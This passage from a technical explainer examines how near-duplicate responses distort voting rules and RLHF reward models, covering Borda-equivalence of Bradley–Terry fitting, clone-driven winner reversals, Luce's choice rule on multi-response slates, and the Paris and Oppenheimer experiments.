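Only the last four voters separate *a* from *b*. When everyone runs, *d* has the fewest first choices and is eliminated, its ballots pass to *a*, and *a* goes on to win. If either *a* or *b* withdraws, two ballots pass to *d*, raising its first choices from 10 to 12. With only 11, *c* is then eliminated first. Its ballots pass to *d*, which beats the remaining member of the pair by 23 to 22. Larger versions of the example can make the share of voters who separate the pair arbitrarily close to zero.

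The results are better for three candidates. If there is no tie for the winner, instant runoff meets the weaker requirement when no more than a third of voters separate the pair, and Ranked Pairs and Schulze meet it however many voters do. Ranked Pairs and Schulze also meet it with any number of candidates when there is a Condorcet winner, as there is in most large elections, because that candidate still beats everyone else after a loser is removed. It is not known whether any sensible rule meets the weaker requirement in every election with four or more candidates. Delemazure suggests looking at rules that choose the winner partly by chance, and requiring only that the probabilities change little. Maximal lotteries, a rule of this kind, already handle perfect clones.

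### Near-clones in real rankings

The proofs show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Delemazure therefore tested the rules on three sets of real rankings.

The Scottish data cover 1,070 local elections, counting only the voters who ranked every candidate. None of the elections contained perfect clones. In the average election, 24% of voters separated even the closest pair. When at most a fifth of voters separated two candidates, the two belonged to the same party 99.4% of the time.

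The mini-juries come from an experiment in which a language model drafted statements meant to express a group's shared view. In each of 2,581 cases, five people ranked four statements. Of the three datasets, this one is most like a pool of responses, since one model wrote all four statements from the same opinions. Perfect clones appeared in 36.5% of cases. Random rankings of the same size would produce them in 17.3%, because with so few voters, candidates often end up side by side in every ranking by chance.

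In 48 figure skating competitions, seven to nine judges ranked 14 to 30 skaters. Perfect clones appeared in 22 of the competitions, mainly because the judges largely agreed.

For each pair of near-clones (separated by at least one voter but no more than a fifth of them), Delemazure checked whether either candidate could withdraw without changing the outcome. The table shows how often this was so:

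| Rule | Mini-juries | Scottish elections | Figure skating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 85% | 94% | 100% |
| Ranked Pairs | 83% | 94% | 100% |
| Borda | 71% | 84% | 100% |
| Plurality | 73% | 84% | 100% |

The rules designed for perfect clones keep much of their advantage with imperfect ones, though without a guarantee. For perfect clones in the mini-juries, instant runoff and Ranked Pairs passed every time, as they must, while Borda and plurality passed 91% of the time. All four rules did well in figure skating because most competitions had a clear winner. The tests covered only who won, but a policy trained on scores can also respond to changes further down the ranking, so these figures may understate the effect of near-clones on a Borda-like reward.

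All four rules met the weaker requirement for at least 90% of all pairs, but Delemazure concludes that this requirement may be too easy to satisfy in practice to mean much. In the mini-juries, instant runoff failed it for 5% of the pairs that two of the five people separated, and for only 3% of the pairs that all five separated. Pairs that far apart usually include an obvious loser, who can withdraw without affecting anything.

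### Whether the number of similar candidates should count

Zavist and Tideman defend the criterion by treating each candidate as a point in a space of attributes, with clones at the same point. An attractive rule should pick the best point, regardless of how many candidates are there. They describe this as the achievable part of a larger ideal, that the choice between two candidates should never depend on who else is running. No practical rule can achieve the whole ideal, because majority preferences can form a cycle.

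They also concede that candidates may be neighbours in every ranking without being close in the space, because no voter had the preferences that would separate them. The full and thin museum responses, despite their obvious difference in quality, could be clones in this sense if nobody ranked the café response between them. Adding a response of middling quality to the pool could separate them.

Not everyone accepts the criterion. Borda justified his rule by arguing that each candidate ranked below another should add equally to the estimate of the higher candidate's merit, so beating five similar rivals counts for more than beating one. Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of paradoxes afflicting various voting procedures*, surveyed 17 procedures and favoured those of Copeland and Kemeny, both of which fail Tideman's criterion. According to *The Schulze Method of Voting*, Felsenthal has declined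 in several works to discuss the Schulze method because it is independent of clones.

Borda's argument works best when each comparison provides separate evidence. Comparisons involving near-copies of the same response mostly don't, and Procaccia and colleagues argue that a near-copy adds little new information about annotators' preferences.

The count can still be informative about other things. If a model solves a problem fifty times and reaches the same answer in forty, that answer is more likely to be right. A developer may also want to know how often people would prefer a new response to one from the current model, in which case common kinds of response should count for more. This requires a pool that reflects the model's actual output, without filtering or merging.

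## How near-duplicates change a reward fitted to pairs

Under ideal conditions, standard reward fitting ranks responses in the same order as their Borda scores, so it shares the Borda rule's sensitivity to clones. The proof shows which of those conditions matter.

### Why the fit follows Borda scores

Take a single prompt, and let $D$ be the distribution from which developers draw responses for comparison, so that $D(y)$ is the share of draws that produce response $y$. They draw both responses in a pair independently from $D$. Suppose they have enough labels to know the exact rate $P(y \succ z)$ at which people prefer $y$ to $z$, and suppose each response can take any score, whatever scores the others have. The average Bradley–Terry loss is then

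$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

Halpern and colleagues give a proof in three steps.

1. Differentiate the loss with respect to the score of one response, $y$. The result is $D(y)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))-P(y\succ z)\big]$.
2. At the minimum this is zero, so $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[P(y\succ z)]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))]$. The left side is the Borda score of $y$, its actual average win rate. The right side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict.
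3. The right side equals $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\sigma(t-r(z))]$ is the same function for every response and always increases with $t$. A response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The fit reproduces each response's average win rate, but it may get individual pairs badly wrong. Since the average is over $D$, changing the mix of responses can change the scores even if every $P(y \succ z)$ stays the same.

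A response that wins every comparison has no finite best score, because raising its score always reduces the loss. Developers can avoid this by adding a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$, that discourages large scores. Procaccia and colleagues show that each actual win rate then equals the predicted one plus $\lambda r(y)$. That sum also increases with the score, so ranking responses by score still gives the Borda ranking.

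Drawing both responses independently from the same pool matters more. If developers pair the best response in each batch with the worst, different responses face different opponents, and step 3 no longer works. A response that wins 70% of its comparisons against weak opponents can score lower than one that wins half against strong opponents. Each response's total predicted wins still match its total actual wins, so the scores still depend on which responses were compared with each other, but the simple Borda ranking no longer applies.

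Ernst Zermelo published the equation in step 2 in a 1929 paper on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford did so in 1957. All of them assumed that a single set of scores generated the outcomes. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with the version of the result closest to their own. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated the result for RLHF and acknowledged related work by Rajkumar and Agarwal from 2014. *Distributional Preference Learning* assumes uniformly sampled pairs and unrestricted scores, but allows the labels to depend on information not given to the reward model, such as who the annotator was.

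### A clone that changes the winner

Procaccia and colleagues use the Borda result to show that adding one clone can change which response scores highest. Their example has three responses and three types of annotator, all of whom follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The table gives the exponential of each annotator's score for each response, so an annotator with entries of 100 and 10 for two responses chooses the first with probability 100/110.

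| Response | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| *b* | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| *c* | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Between *a* and *b*, the first two types choose *a* about 91% of the time and the third type 1% of the time. Over the whole population, *a* beats *b* at a rate of $0.4\times0.91+0.3\times0.91+0.3\times0.01=0.64$. By the same calculation, *b* beats *c* 64% of the time, and *c* beats *a* 55% of the time.

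We now add *c′*, an exact clone of *c*, and each wins half of the comparisons between them. The Borda scores below are sums of win rates, including 0.50 for each response against itself. The fitted scores, shown relative to *c*, come from solving the equation in step 2 numerically without a penalty.

| Response | Borda score, three responses | Fitted score | Borda score, with *c′* | Fitted score |
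|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1.59 | 0.24 | 2.04 | 0.13 |
| *b* | 1.50 | 0.12 | 2.14 | 0.23 |
| *c* | 1.41 | 0 | 1.91 | 0 |
| *c′* | – | – | 1.91 | 0 |

The clone of *c* puts *b* ahead of *a* because *b* does well against *c*, *a* does not, and that difference now counts twice. The fit now predicts that people prefer *a* to *b* about 48% of the time, although the true rate is still 64%. If the base model writes *a* and *b* equally often, an ideal policy with $\beta$ at 10 chooses *a* over *b* 77% of the time before the clone is added and 27% afterwards.

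Standard fitting fails the clone criterion that Procaccia and colleagues adapted from voting theory, because even a perfect copy changes the scores by a fixed amount. An almost perfect copy has nearly the same effect, so looking only for exact duplicates would not solve the problem.

The effect depends on the share of the pool made up of versions of *c*, not on the number of distinct texts. If *a* and *b* are equally common, *b* overtakes *a* once versions of *c* make up more than about 42% of the responses drawn for comparison. When a model gives the same kind of answer 80% of the time, as in the earlier museum example, the share is well above that threshold.

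The majority preferences in this example form a cycle: *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*, so it is debatable whether *a* should have won. But a clone can also change the winner when there is no cycle. Suppose 60% prefer *a* to *b*, 55% prefer *a* to *c*, and 70% prefer *b* to *c*. Then *a* beats both *b* and *c* head to head and has the highest Borda score, 1.65 against 1.60 for *b*. Adding a second copy of *c* puts *b* ahead, 2.30 to 2.20.

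Cloning can still change the ranking when each set of votes is reduced to a majority label. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting a reward to such labels amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. In the example from Procaccia and colleagues, each of the three original responses wins one contest. After the cloning, *b* wins two and the others still win one each, so *b* alone ranks first.

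### Why clones need disagreement to do harm

With enough data, exact clones don't distort the fitted scores if a single Bradley–Terry model generated all the labels. The expected loss on each pair is lowest when the score gap implies the true preference rate, so the true scores minimise the total expected loss however often each pair appears.

This holds when labels are plentiful. When they are limited, a pool full of clones leaves fewer labels for comparing different kinds of answer, so the scores are less precise. Collecting more labels reduces this problem. A penalty on large scores also makes the result depend slightly on the pool, but less so as developers weaken the penalty.

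When annotators differ, their combined preferences may not fit any single set of scores. In the example above, *a* beats *b* 64% of the time, and *b* beats *c* at the same rate. A Bradley–Terry model that matches those two rates predicts that *a* beats *c* 76% of the time, but the true rate is 45%. No set of scores can match all three rates, so the fitted model must have some error, and how often each pair is compared determines which errors matter most.

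Labels can conflict even when they come from one person. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Their examples include combining labels collected under different instructions. One part of the HH-RLHF dataset compares responses by helpfulness and another by harmlessness, so a single annotator could prefer one response in the first part and the other in the second without being inconsistent. Annotators can also make errors that do not follow the logistic formula. Either hidden context or these errors can prevent one set of scores from explaining all the comparisons, which allows clones to affect the result.

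In the example, *a* has the highest average score across annotators, at 2.53 against 2.30 for *b*, but Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover such averages from pairwise choices. Suppose everyone scores *y* above *x* by 0.69, so that *x* wins a third of the time. If instead half the people score *y* higher by 6.9 and the other half score it lower by 0.69, *x* still wins a third of the time, but the average gap is 3.1. Since the labels are the same in both populations, the average gap cannot serve as a general test of whether a fit is correct. The narrower objection to clones is that their number changes the reward without adding any information about what people prefer.

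### A worse copy can help the original

A slightly worse copy can help the original more than an equal copy can. In the earlier voting example, 60% of people preferred A to both B and its worse copy B′, and everyone preferred B to B′. The wins over B′ raised B's average win rate to $(0.4+1)/2=0.7$, above A's 0.6. A reward fitted to the same preferences also ranks B first. The following figures are original calculations using only the equation in step 2, not published results. Adding B′ moves A's fitted score from 0.41 above B's to 0.31 below it. If the base model writes A and B equally often, the chance that an ideal policy with $\beta=10$ chooses A over B falls from 98% to 5%. This can happen without anyone seeing three responses at once, so it is not a psychological decoy effect.

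In the museum example, A would be the café response, B the full museum response and B′ the thin one. The full museum response wins easily against the thin one, and the café response does not get these easy wins.

This assumes that all three pairs appear equally often. If developers compare the two museum responses less often, the full one gets fewer easy wins. In the Bradley–Terry fit, A and B tie when the B–B′ pair appears a third as often as each of the other two pairs, and A stays ahead when it appears less often than that.

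The calculation also assumes that nearly everyone notices the small difference. If only 80% preferred B to B′, A and B would tie with average win rates of 60%. If B and B′ differed by only 0.1 in a shared Bradley–Terry score, B would beat B′ 52.5% of the time and A would remain well ahead. So the effect depends on a difference that is small in value but easy to see, such as an omitted fact or an obvious mistake. When two responses are nearly identical, an annotator can quickly find a missing sentence and choose confidently.

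The larger the majority for A, the more inferior copies of B it takes to put B ahead. If 75% prefer A to B and to every copy, it takes three copies, and at 90% it takes nine. These counts again assume that all pairs are equally frequent and that everyone prefers B to its copies. Keeping only pairs with a clear winner could make the problem worse, because it would keep the easy comparisons between an original and its flawed copies and remove close contests between different kinds of answer.

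### The Paris experiment

The earlier "Describe Paris" simulation is a version of the *a*, *b*, *c* example with real text. Procaccia and colleagues gave the three types of simulated annotator these tastes:

| Topic | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | really like | mildly interested | very uninterested |
| Art | mildly interested | very uninterested | really like |
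| Food | very uninterested | really like | mildly interested |

Romance stands in for *a*, art for *b* and food for *c*. For each label, the researchers drew two topics at random, with repeats allowed, and had GPT-4o-mini write one brief description for each. They then drew an annotator type and told the model to choose between the descriptions as that kind of visitor would. In the second dataset, they added "restaurants" as a fourth topic but left the annotators' instructions unchanged. This raised the share of descriptions about eating from a third to a half. Each dataset had 1,000 labels.

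The researchers turned each description into an embedding and trained a small two-layer neural network to score it, averaging the results over 20 training runs. When they added the restaurant descriptions, the topic with the highest average reward changed from romance to art, as the Borda result predicts. With their proposed reweighted version of the fit, each topic's score was roughly the same on both datasets.

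The experiment extends the result to conditions where the theorem does not strictly apply. Each description appeared in only one comparison, and the network had to generalise from the embeddings instead of learning a separate score for each response. The experiment also shows that the extra responses need not be nearly identical in wording. Descriptions of Parisian restaurants and French cuisine are different texts, but annotators who care only about the topic would value them similarly.

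However, the researchers used simulated annotators and a single prompt, and they chose a population in which clones should matter. They note that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might be more balanced than descriptions written to focus on one topic.

They also argue that the datasets are too large for chance alone to explain the change. The 20 runs reduce randomness from training, but not from which labels the datasets happened to contain. Only about 220 of the 1,000 labels in the original dataset compare romance with art. If the simulated annotators always followed the rankings in the table, a rough calculation suggests that a fresh dataset of this size would put art above romance about one time in ten, even without restaurants. Repeating the experiment with many freshly drawn datasets would measure the effect better. For now, the main support comes from the theorem, which the experiment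 illustrates.

### When one network scores every response

The Borda result applies when each response can have its own score, but a practical reward model uses the same parameters to score every response to every prompt. Sharing parameters does not remove the effect of equal clones. Even if the network gives *c* and *c′* the same score, as the unrestricted fit already did, the pairs containing each one still contribute to the loss, so the number of pairs still matters.

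The effect of an inferior copy is less certain. If the network cannot distinguish B from B′, it must give them the same score, and the easy wins no longer help B. The best fit then keeps A ahead by 0.41. If the network can distinguish them, it might learn to reward detail in general, because everyone prefers the full museum response to the thin one. That would also raise the full museum response's score relative to the café response, which is less detailed but which most people prefer, and it could affect scores for other prompts. This is plausible given how such models generalise, but the Borda result neither proves it nor rules it out.

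Shared parameters can also make a reward model reverse a unanimous preference. The unrestricted fit avoids this error because a response that everyone consistently prefers to another has the higher Borda score, and so the higher unrestricted score. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that the reversal can occur in a linear reward model, which scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found that it can also occur in more flexible models.

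They give a small example with a single annotator. Each response has two numerical features, and the annotator gives the second ten times as much weight as the first:

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Annotator's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c* | –0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

(The numbers are one instance of their general construction.) The annotator prefers *a* to both others and *c* to *b*. We then fit a linear reward whose two weights must form a vector of length 1. Almost all the reduction in loss comes from separating *a* from the other two, which requires a large weight on the first feature. The best fit puts nearly all the weight there, so *c* scores slightly below *b*, contrary to the annotator's choice. This error adds almost nothing to the loss because *b* and *c* are so close.

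The limit on the weights is artificial, but disagreement between annotators can have a similar effect, because conflicting labels on a pair keep its fitted score gap moderate. Hollender and Kraiczy's main construction uses annotators who disagree about every pair except one pair of near-duplicates, which the fitted reward gets wrong.

With linear rewards, four responses are enough for the construction. For polynomials, the proof uses more responses as the reward becomes more flexible, from eight at degree two to 112 at degree ten. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that the error can occur in neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitable limits on the parameters. These are worst-case results and do not measure how often a large reward model trained on real preferences makes this mistake. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure based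 on a linear programme that avoids the error by preserving every unanimous preference.

When scores are unrestricted, a clear preference for B over its near-duplicate B′ counts as much as any other label and can raise B's score above A's. In a linear model, the same preference may have so little influence that B′ scores higher than B. A large neural network falls somewhere between these extremes, depending partly on how well its internal representation separates the two texts.

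In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide the reward model's excess loss into two parts. One part arises because responses that the representation cannot distinguish must receive the same score. The other comes from preferences that no set of scores can reproduce, even when the representation distinguishes the responses. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. If the representation merges A and B, the model must predict 50% for that pair. Separating all three responses removes that constraint, but still no set of scores can reproduce the cycle.

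A more detailed representation tends to reduce the first part and increase the second. Dong and colleagues ran experiments with synthetic data and three preference datasets (jokes, sushi and chatbot responses), and often found the lowest total at an intermediate level of detail. They did not vary the number of near-duplicates. Their results suggest that a better representation would help a reward model distinguish a flawed copy from the original, but would not by itself resolve the disagreement that makes the pool's composition matter.

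### Rankings against a single opponent

As one kind of response fills more of the pool, each response's Borda score moves towards its win rate against that kind. In the limit, all comparisons have the same opponent. Benchmarks for language models often use this arrangement to save money. A judge compares every model with one reference model, the *anchor*, instead of comparing all pairs.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of anchor matters. They had five model judges compare every pair of 22 models on each of the 750 prompts in the Arena-Hard benchmark, which produced about 866,000 judgements. They then ranked the models again using only the comparisons with one anchor, and repeated this with each model as the anchor.

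With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model. The ranking it produced had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the ranking from all pairs, where 1 means the same order. About five of the 231 pairs of models were in a different order. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set, with a correlation of 0.818, or about 21 pairs in a different order.

The choice of anchor also affected how well the rankings agreed with human votes from Chatbot Arena, at least as much as the choice of judge did. Depending on the judge, the best and worst anchors differed by 0.18 to 0.31 in their correlation with the human ranking. When the rankings used all pairs, the best and worst judges differed by 0.18.

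Very strong and very weak anchors did badly mainly because they provided little information. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those comparisons could not show which of the others was better. Adding prompts improved the average anchor, which nearly matched the full comparison at around 600 prompts, but o3 remained well behind as an anchor.

This is evidence that rankings depend on the comparison set, but not that near-duplicates distort rewards. The study ranked models across many prompts rather than responses to one prompt, and it did not add clones. A loss of information is also different from the change in weighting that moved *b* above *a*. That change would persist with unlimited labels.

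The weighting problem does arise on leaderboards that rank models by their average win rate against all others. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) contrasts this with counting the tasks on which one model does at least as well as another. That count depends only on the two models' results, so adding or removing other models cannot change it. But the resulting majorities can form a cycle, and then they do not give a complete ranking.

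Training against a fixed opponent, as in NVIDIA's method for Nemotron 3.5, involves a similar trade-off. The reward depends on the chosen opponent instead of the rest of the batch. If that opponent almost always wins, the judge's preferences provide little information about which of the policy's responses is better. If it is a museum response, the policy learns to write whatever people prefer to museum responses, even when they would prefer a different answer in a direct comparison.

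## When annotators choose among three or more responses

When annotators pick the best of three or more responses, exact clones can change which response scores highest even if the pool contains only two kinds of response, and the kind most people prefer can get the lower score. This happens because of the formula that extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer slates. With pairs, exact clones can change the top scorer only if the pool contains at least three kinds.

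### Luce's choice rule

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out the formula in 1959. Each option $s$ has a positive value $v_s$, and the chance that someone chooses it from a slate $S$ is its share of the total value:

$$P(s\mid S)=\frac{v_s}{\sum_{t\in S}v_t}$$

If $v_s$ is the exponential of a score, this is the softmax function, and for a slate of two it is the Bradley–Terry model. The ratio of two options' choice probabilities is $v_s/v_t$, which does not depend on the other options on the slate, so the rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

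*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses three one-word guesses at a person's favourite pet, "dog", "cat" and "feline", to show why Luce's rule is implausible for text. Half the population likes dogs and half likes cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get half the choices when they are the only options. Luce's rule then implies that adding "feline" leaves each word with a third. But a synonym for "cat" gives dog lovers no reason to switch, so half the people should still choose "dog", while the cat lovers divide between "cat" and "feline".

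The economist Gérard Debreu made this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using the example of a choice between a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's Eighth Symphony under either of two conductors. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives a version with a train and three buses that are identical except for their colour. When travellers choose between the train and one bus, they take the bus 60% of the time. When all four are available, each bus gets 20% of the choices and the train gets 40%. Every bus ranks above the train in the pairs, but the full slate reverses that ranking. No set of Luce values can produce both results, because values that fit the pairs would give the train only 18% of the choices in the full slate.

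Luce's rule follows if each person adds a random bonus to every option's score and picks the highest total, provided the bonuses are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. A second copy of an option then gets its own bonus, and so a second chance at the highest total. Independence is the wrong assumption for two buses, or two wordings of one answer, because whatever makes a traveller like one bus also makes her like the other.

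Luce's rule can also fail when options overlap only in part. In another of Gul and colleagues' examples, one airline flies to two destinations and two smaller airlines fly to one each. Travellers are equally likely to want either destination and don't care which airline they use. The large airline gets three quarters of the choices against either small one, but half when all three compete. Luce's rule would predict 60% for the three-way choice. The same could happen to a response that covers both museums and cafés when it competes with one response about museums and another about cafés.

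People's preferences stay fixed in all these examples. The attraction effect, in which a decoy raises its target's share, also violates IIA, but there the decoy changes how people judge the options.

### How the preferred answer gets the lower score

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer museum responses to "Describe Paris" and 40% prefer café responses. Every annotator likes all museum responses equally and all café responses equally. Xu and colleagues call this a dichotomy model and use it because it makes the failure easy to see.

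Now show everyone two museum responses and one café response. The museum lovers split their choices, so the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Given enough labels, the fitted scores reproduce these shares exactly. With $r_m$ for the museum score and $r_c$ for the café score,

$$\frac{e^{r_m}}{2e^{r_m}+e^{r_c}}=0.3,\qquad\frac{e^{r_c}}{2e^{r_m}+e^{r_c}}=0.4$$

Dividing the second equation by the first gives $r_c-r_m=\ln(4/3)\approx0.29$, so the café response scores higher. If the same annotators, with unchanged tastes, had chosen from a slate with one response of each kind, the shares would have been 0.6 and 0.4, and the same calculation would give $r_c-r_m=\ln(2/3)\approx-0.41$.

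Asking annotators for the single best response is a plurality vote, so similar responses can split the vote, as in Tideman's class election. The softmax fit then turns the vote shares into scores.

In training, the mix varies from slate to slate because developers draw the responses from a model. Xu and colleagues prove when the reversal happens under these conditions. Let $\zeta$ be the share of the base policy's responses that are of the majority's preferred kind, $K$ the number of responses in a slate, and $p$ the share of annotators in the majority. The fit gives the minority's kind the higher score if $p<F(\zeta)$, where

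$$F(\zeta)=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^K}{1-\zeta^K-(1-\zeta)^K}$$

The formula has a simple interpretation:

1. A slate with only one kind of response carries no information about the gap between the two kinds, so only mixed slates matter. The denominator is the chance of drawing one.
2. Among mixed slates, the majority's kind makes up a fraction $F(\zeta)$ of the responses on average.
3. If both kinds had the same score, Luce's rule would predict that annotators pick the majority's kind at exactly that rate. They actually pick it at rate $p$.
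4. At the minimum of the loss, predicted and actual choices must balance, as they did for pairs. If $p$ is below $F(\zeta)$, the only way to balance them is to lower the score of the majority's kind.

Take the earlier model that gives a museum response 80% of the time, so that $\zeta=0.8$. For three responses the threshold is $(0.8-0.512)/(1-0.512-0.008)=0.288/0.48$, which is exactly 0.6. Other slate sizes give the following:

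| Responses in the slate | Majority needed to avoid the reversal |
|---|---|
| 2 | more than 50% |
| 3 | more than 60% |
| 4 | more than 66% |
| 5 | more than 70% |
| 9 | more than 77% |

With pairs, the threshold is 50% regardless of what the base policy writes, so the majority's kind always comes out ahead. With very long slates, the threshold approaches $\zeta$. If the base policy writes both kinds equally often, the threshold is 50% for any slate size. The danger therefore arises when the base policy leans towards what most people want, and grows as that lean gets stronger.

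Xu and colleagues ran simulations with the same figures, a 60% majority and a base policy that writes the majority's preferred kind of response 80% of the time. Training on pairs produced policies that wrote what the majority preferred. Training on larger slates produced policies that consistently wrote what the minority preferred, both with a separate reward model and with DPO. For slates of three, 60% is exactly the threshold, and the theorem requires $p$ to be below it, so the theorem applies only to slates of four or more.

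The policy switches completely to the minority's kind of response partly because their training objective multiplies the reward by the number of labels, which makes the KL penalty matter less as the dataset grows. If the reward had a fixed weight, the policy would change less. For slates of four, solving the balance condition in step 4 numerically puts the café score about 0.30 above the museum score. In the earlier formula for the ideal policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{\beta r}$, a larger $\beta$ means a stronger push towards high scores. A $\beta$ of 10 multiplies the odds of a café response by $e^{10\times0.30}\approx20$, raising them from 1 to 4 before training to about 5 to 1. The policy would then write café responses 83% of the time, up from 20%. With the same $\beta$, a reward fitted to pairs would leave it writing museum responses more than 99% of the time.

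If the developers then drew new slates from this café-heavy policy and fitted a new reward to them alone, annotators who prefer cafés would split their votes among the many café responses. The museum score would now come out too high. Over repeated rounds of training, the policy could swing between cafés and museums even though nobody's preferences had changed.

The dichotomy model is an extreme case, since real annotators are rarely indifferent between two versions of an answer. They also make mistakes when they misread or get tired. If such mistakes affected each response separately and caused much of the variation in choices, an extra museum response would take some choices from the café response, and Luce's rule would be closer to the truth. The theorem also assumes that the reward model gives every response of one kind the same score. Experiments are needed to determine how far the reversal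 carries over to real text and a real network.

### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues tested it with one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer in one short sentence. GPT-4 also said no but added information, such as Oppenheimer's role in the Manhattan Project. The researchers sampled 100 responses from each model for training and validation, and another 100 from each for testing.

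Researchers built two training sets of 800 slates. Each slate in the first set had one response from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, and each slate in the second had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. For each slate, the researchers told it to act as someone who wanted to learn more about the question, with probability 0.7, or otherwise as someone who wanted a concise answer. It picked a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time in both sets.

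Luce's rule cannot account for that constancy. If GPT-3.5 wins 30% of the time against one GPT-4 response, the rule predicts that it will win 12.5% of the time against three, but it still won about 30%. The best softmax fit to such data gives GPT-3.5's responses the higher score, because each gets 0.30 of the choices while each GPT-4 response gets $0.7/3\approx0.23$.

The reward model was a version of PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, with an added layer that outputs a score. After training on pairs, it predicted the simulated annotators' choices about 70% of the time on 1,000 test pairs, and it almost always scored the GPT-4 response higher. After training on slates of four, it predicted their choices less than 50% of the time, worse than guessing, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 response higher.

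This result goes further than the theorem in one respect. The reversal happened even though the responses from GPT-4 were not exact clones and the network, which read the actual text, could have given each response its own score.

The demonstration is small. Its results are averages over three training runs on a single prompt, though Xu and colleagues mention similar results with other prompts. A language model given two instructions also fits the dichotomy model more closely than a group of people would. The researchers also chose the three-to-one mix of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 responses, and with that mix the ranking reverses only if fewer than 75% of annotators prefer GPT-4's kind of answer. At 80%, each GPT-4 response would get 27% of the choices and the GPT-3.5 response 20%, so the fitted model would rank them correctly.

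### Splitting slates into pairs

Developers could try to fix this by turning each slate into pairs before fitting, since the reversal does not occur with pairs. Xu and colleagues mention the idea in their closing remarks as a heuristic that might be more robust but could have other flaws, and they did not test it. Whether it works depends on which pairs the developers keep.

Suppose only the winning response is known, and it is recorded as beating each of the others. In the Oppenheimer slates, a win for GPT-3.5 produces three labels in its favour, one against each GPT-4 response. A win for a GPT-4 response produces only one label against GPT-3.5, because the other two are against near-copies of the winner. GPT-3.5 wins 30% of the time, so it averages $0.3\times3=0.9$ wins over GPT-4 per slate, while GPT-4 averages 0.7 over GPT-3.5.

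The table extends this calculation to other ways of splitting the slate. It assumes that annotators who want information rank all three GPT-4 responses above the GPT-3.5 response, and that the rest put the GPT-3.5 response first. The figures are calculated from these assumptions, not measured in an experiment.

| Pairs kept from each slate | Wins for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 | Wins for GPT-3.5 over GPT-4 | GPT-4's win rate |
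|---|---|---|---|
| Winner against every loser | 0.7 | 0.9 | 44% |
| Winner against one loser, drawn at random | 0.23 | 0.30 | 44% |
| Top two, each against everything below | 1.4 | 0.9 | 61% |
| Every pair in a full ranking | 2.1 | 0.9 | 70% |
| Best against worst | 0.7 | 0.3 | 70% |

The first two methods still favour GPT-3.5. They give the same 9 to 7 odds as the softmax fit, and for slates drawn at random from a base policy, they go wrong at the same threshold $F(\zeta)$. Both methods lack information about how the losing responses compare with one another. When a GPT-4 response wins, the annotator would also have preferred the other two GPT-4 responses to GPT-3.5's, but no label records this.

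A full ranking supplies those labels and recovers the true 70%. Asking annotators for only the best and worst responses does the same with less work. Under these assumptions, the best and worst responses in a mixed slate are always of different kinds, so each mixed slate contributes one comparison between kinds, however many copies it contains.

Developers can also fit a full ranking without splitting it into pairs. They usually use the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best response by Luce's rule, then the best of those left, and so on.

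$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(y_j)}}$$

If this model were fitted to full rankings of the Oppenheimer slates, it would correctly put GPT-4 ahead but overstate its win rate at 80%. An annotator who prefers GPT-4 ranks all three of its responses above the GPT-3.5 response, and the formula counts this one preference as three separate defeats for GPT-3.5. On slates with this mix, the fit would put GPT-4's responses ahead even if only 45% of annotators preferred them. Near-copies therefore help each other here, much as they do under the Borda rule, although they hurt each other when annotators choose a single winner. If the model were fitted to only the top two places, the predicted rate would be 65%. This is closer to the truth only because the errors from splitting wins and from counting one preference repeatedly happen to offset each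 other on these slates.

Splitting a full ranking into pairs solves the problem specific to longer slates, but it does not remove the Borda-type clone effects or any influence the rest of the slate had on the annotator's judgement.

### Longer slates in practice

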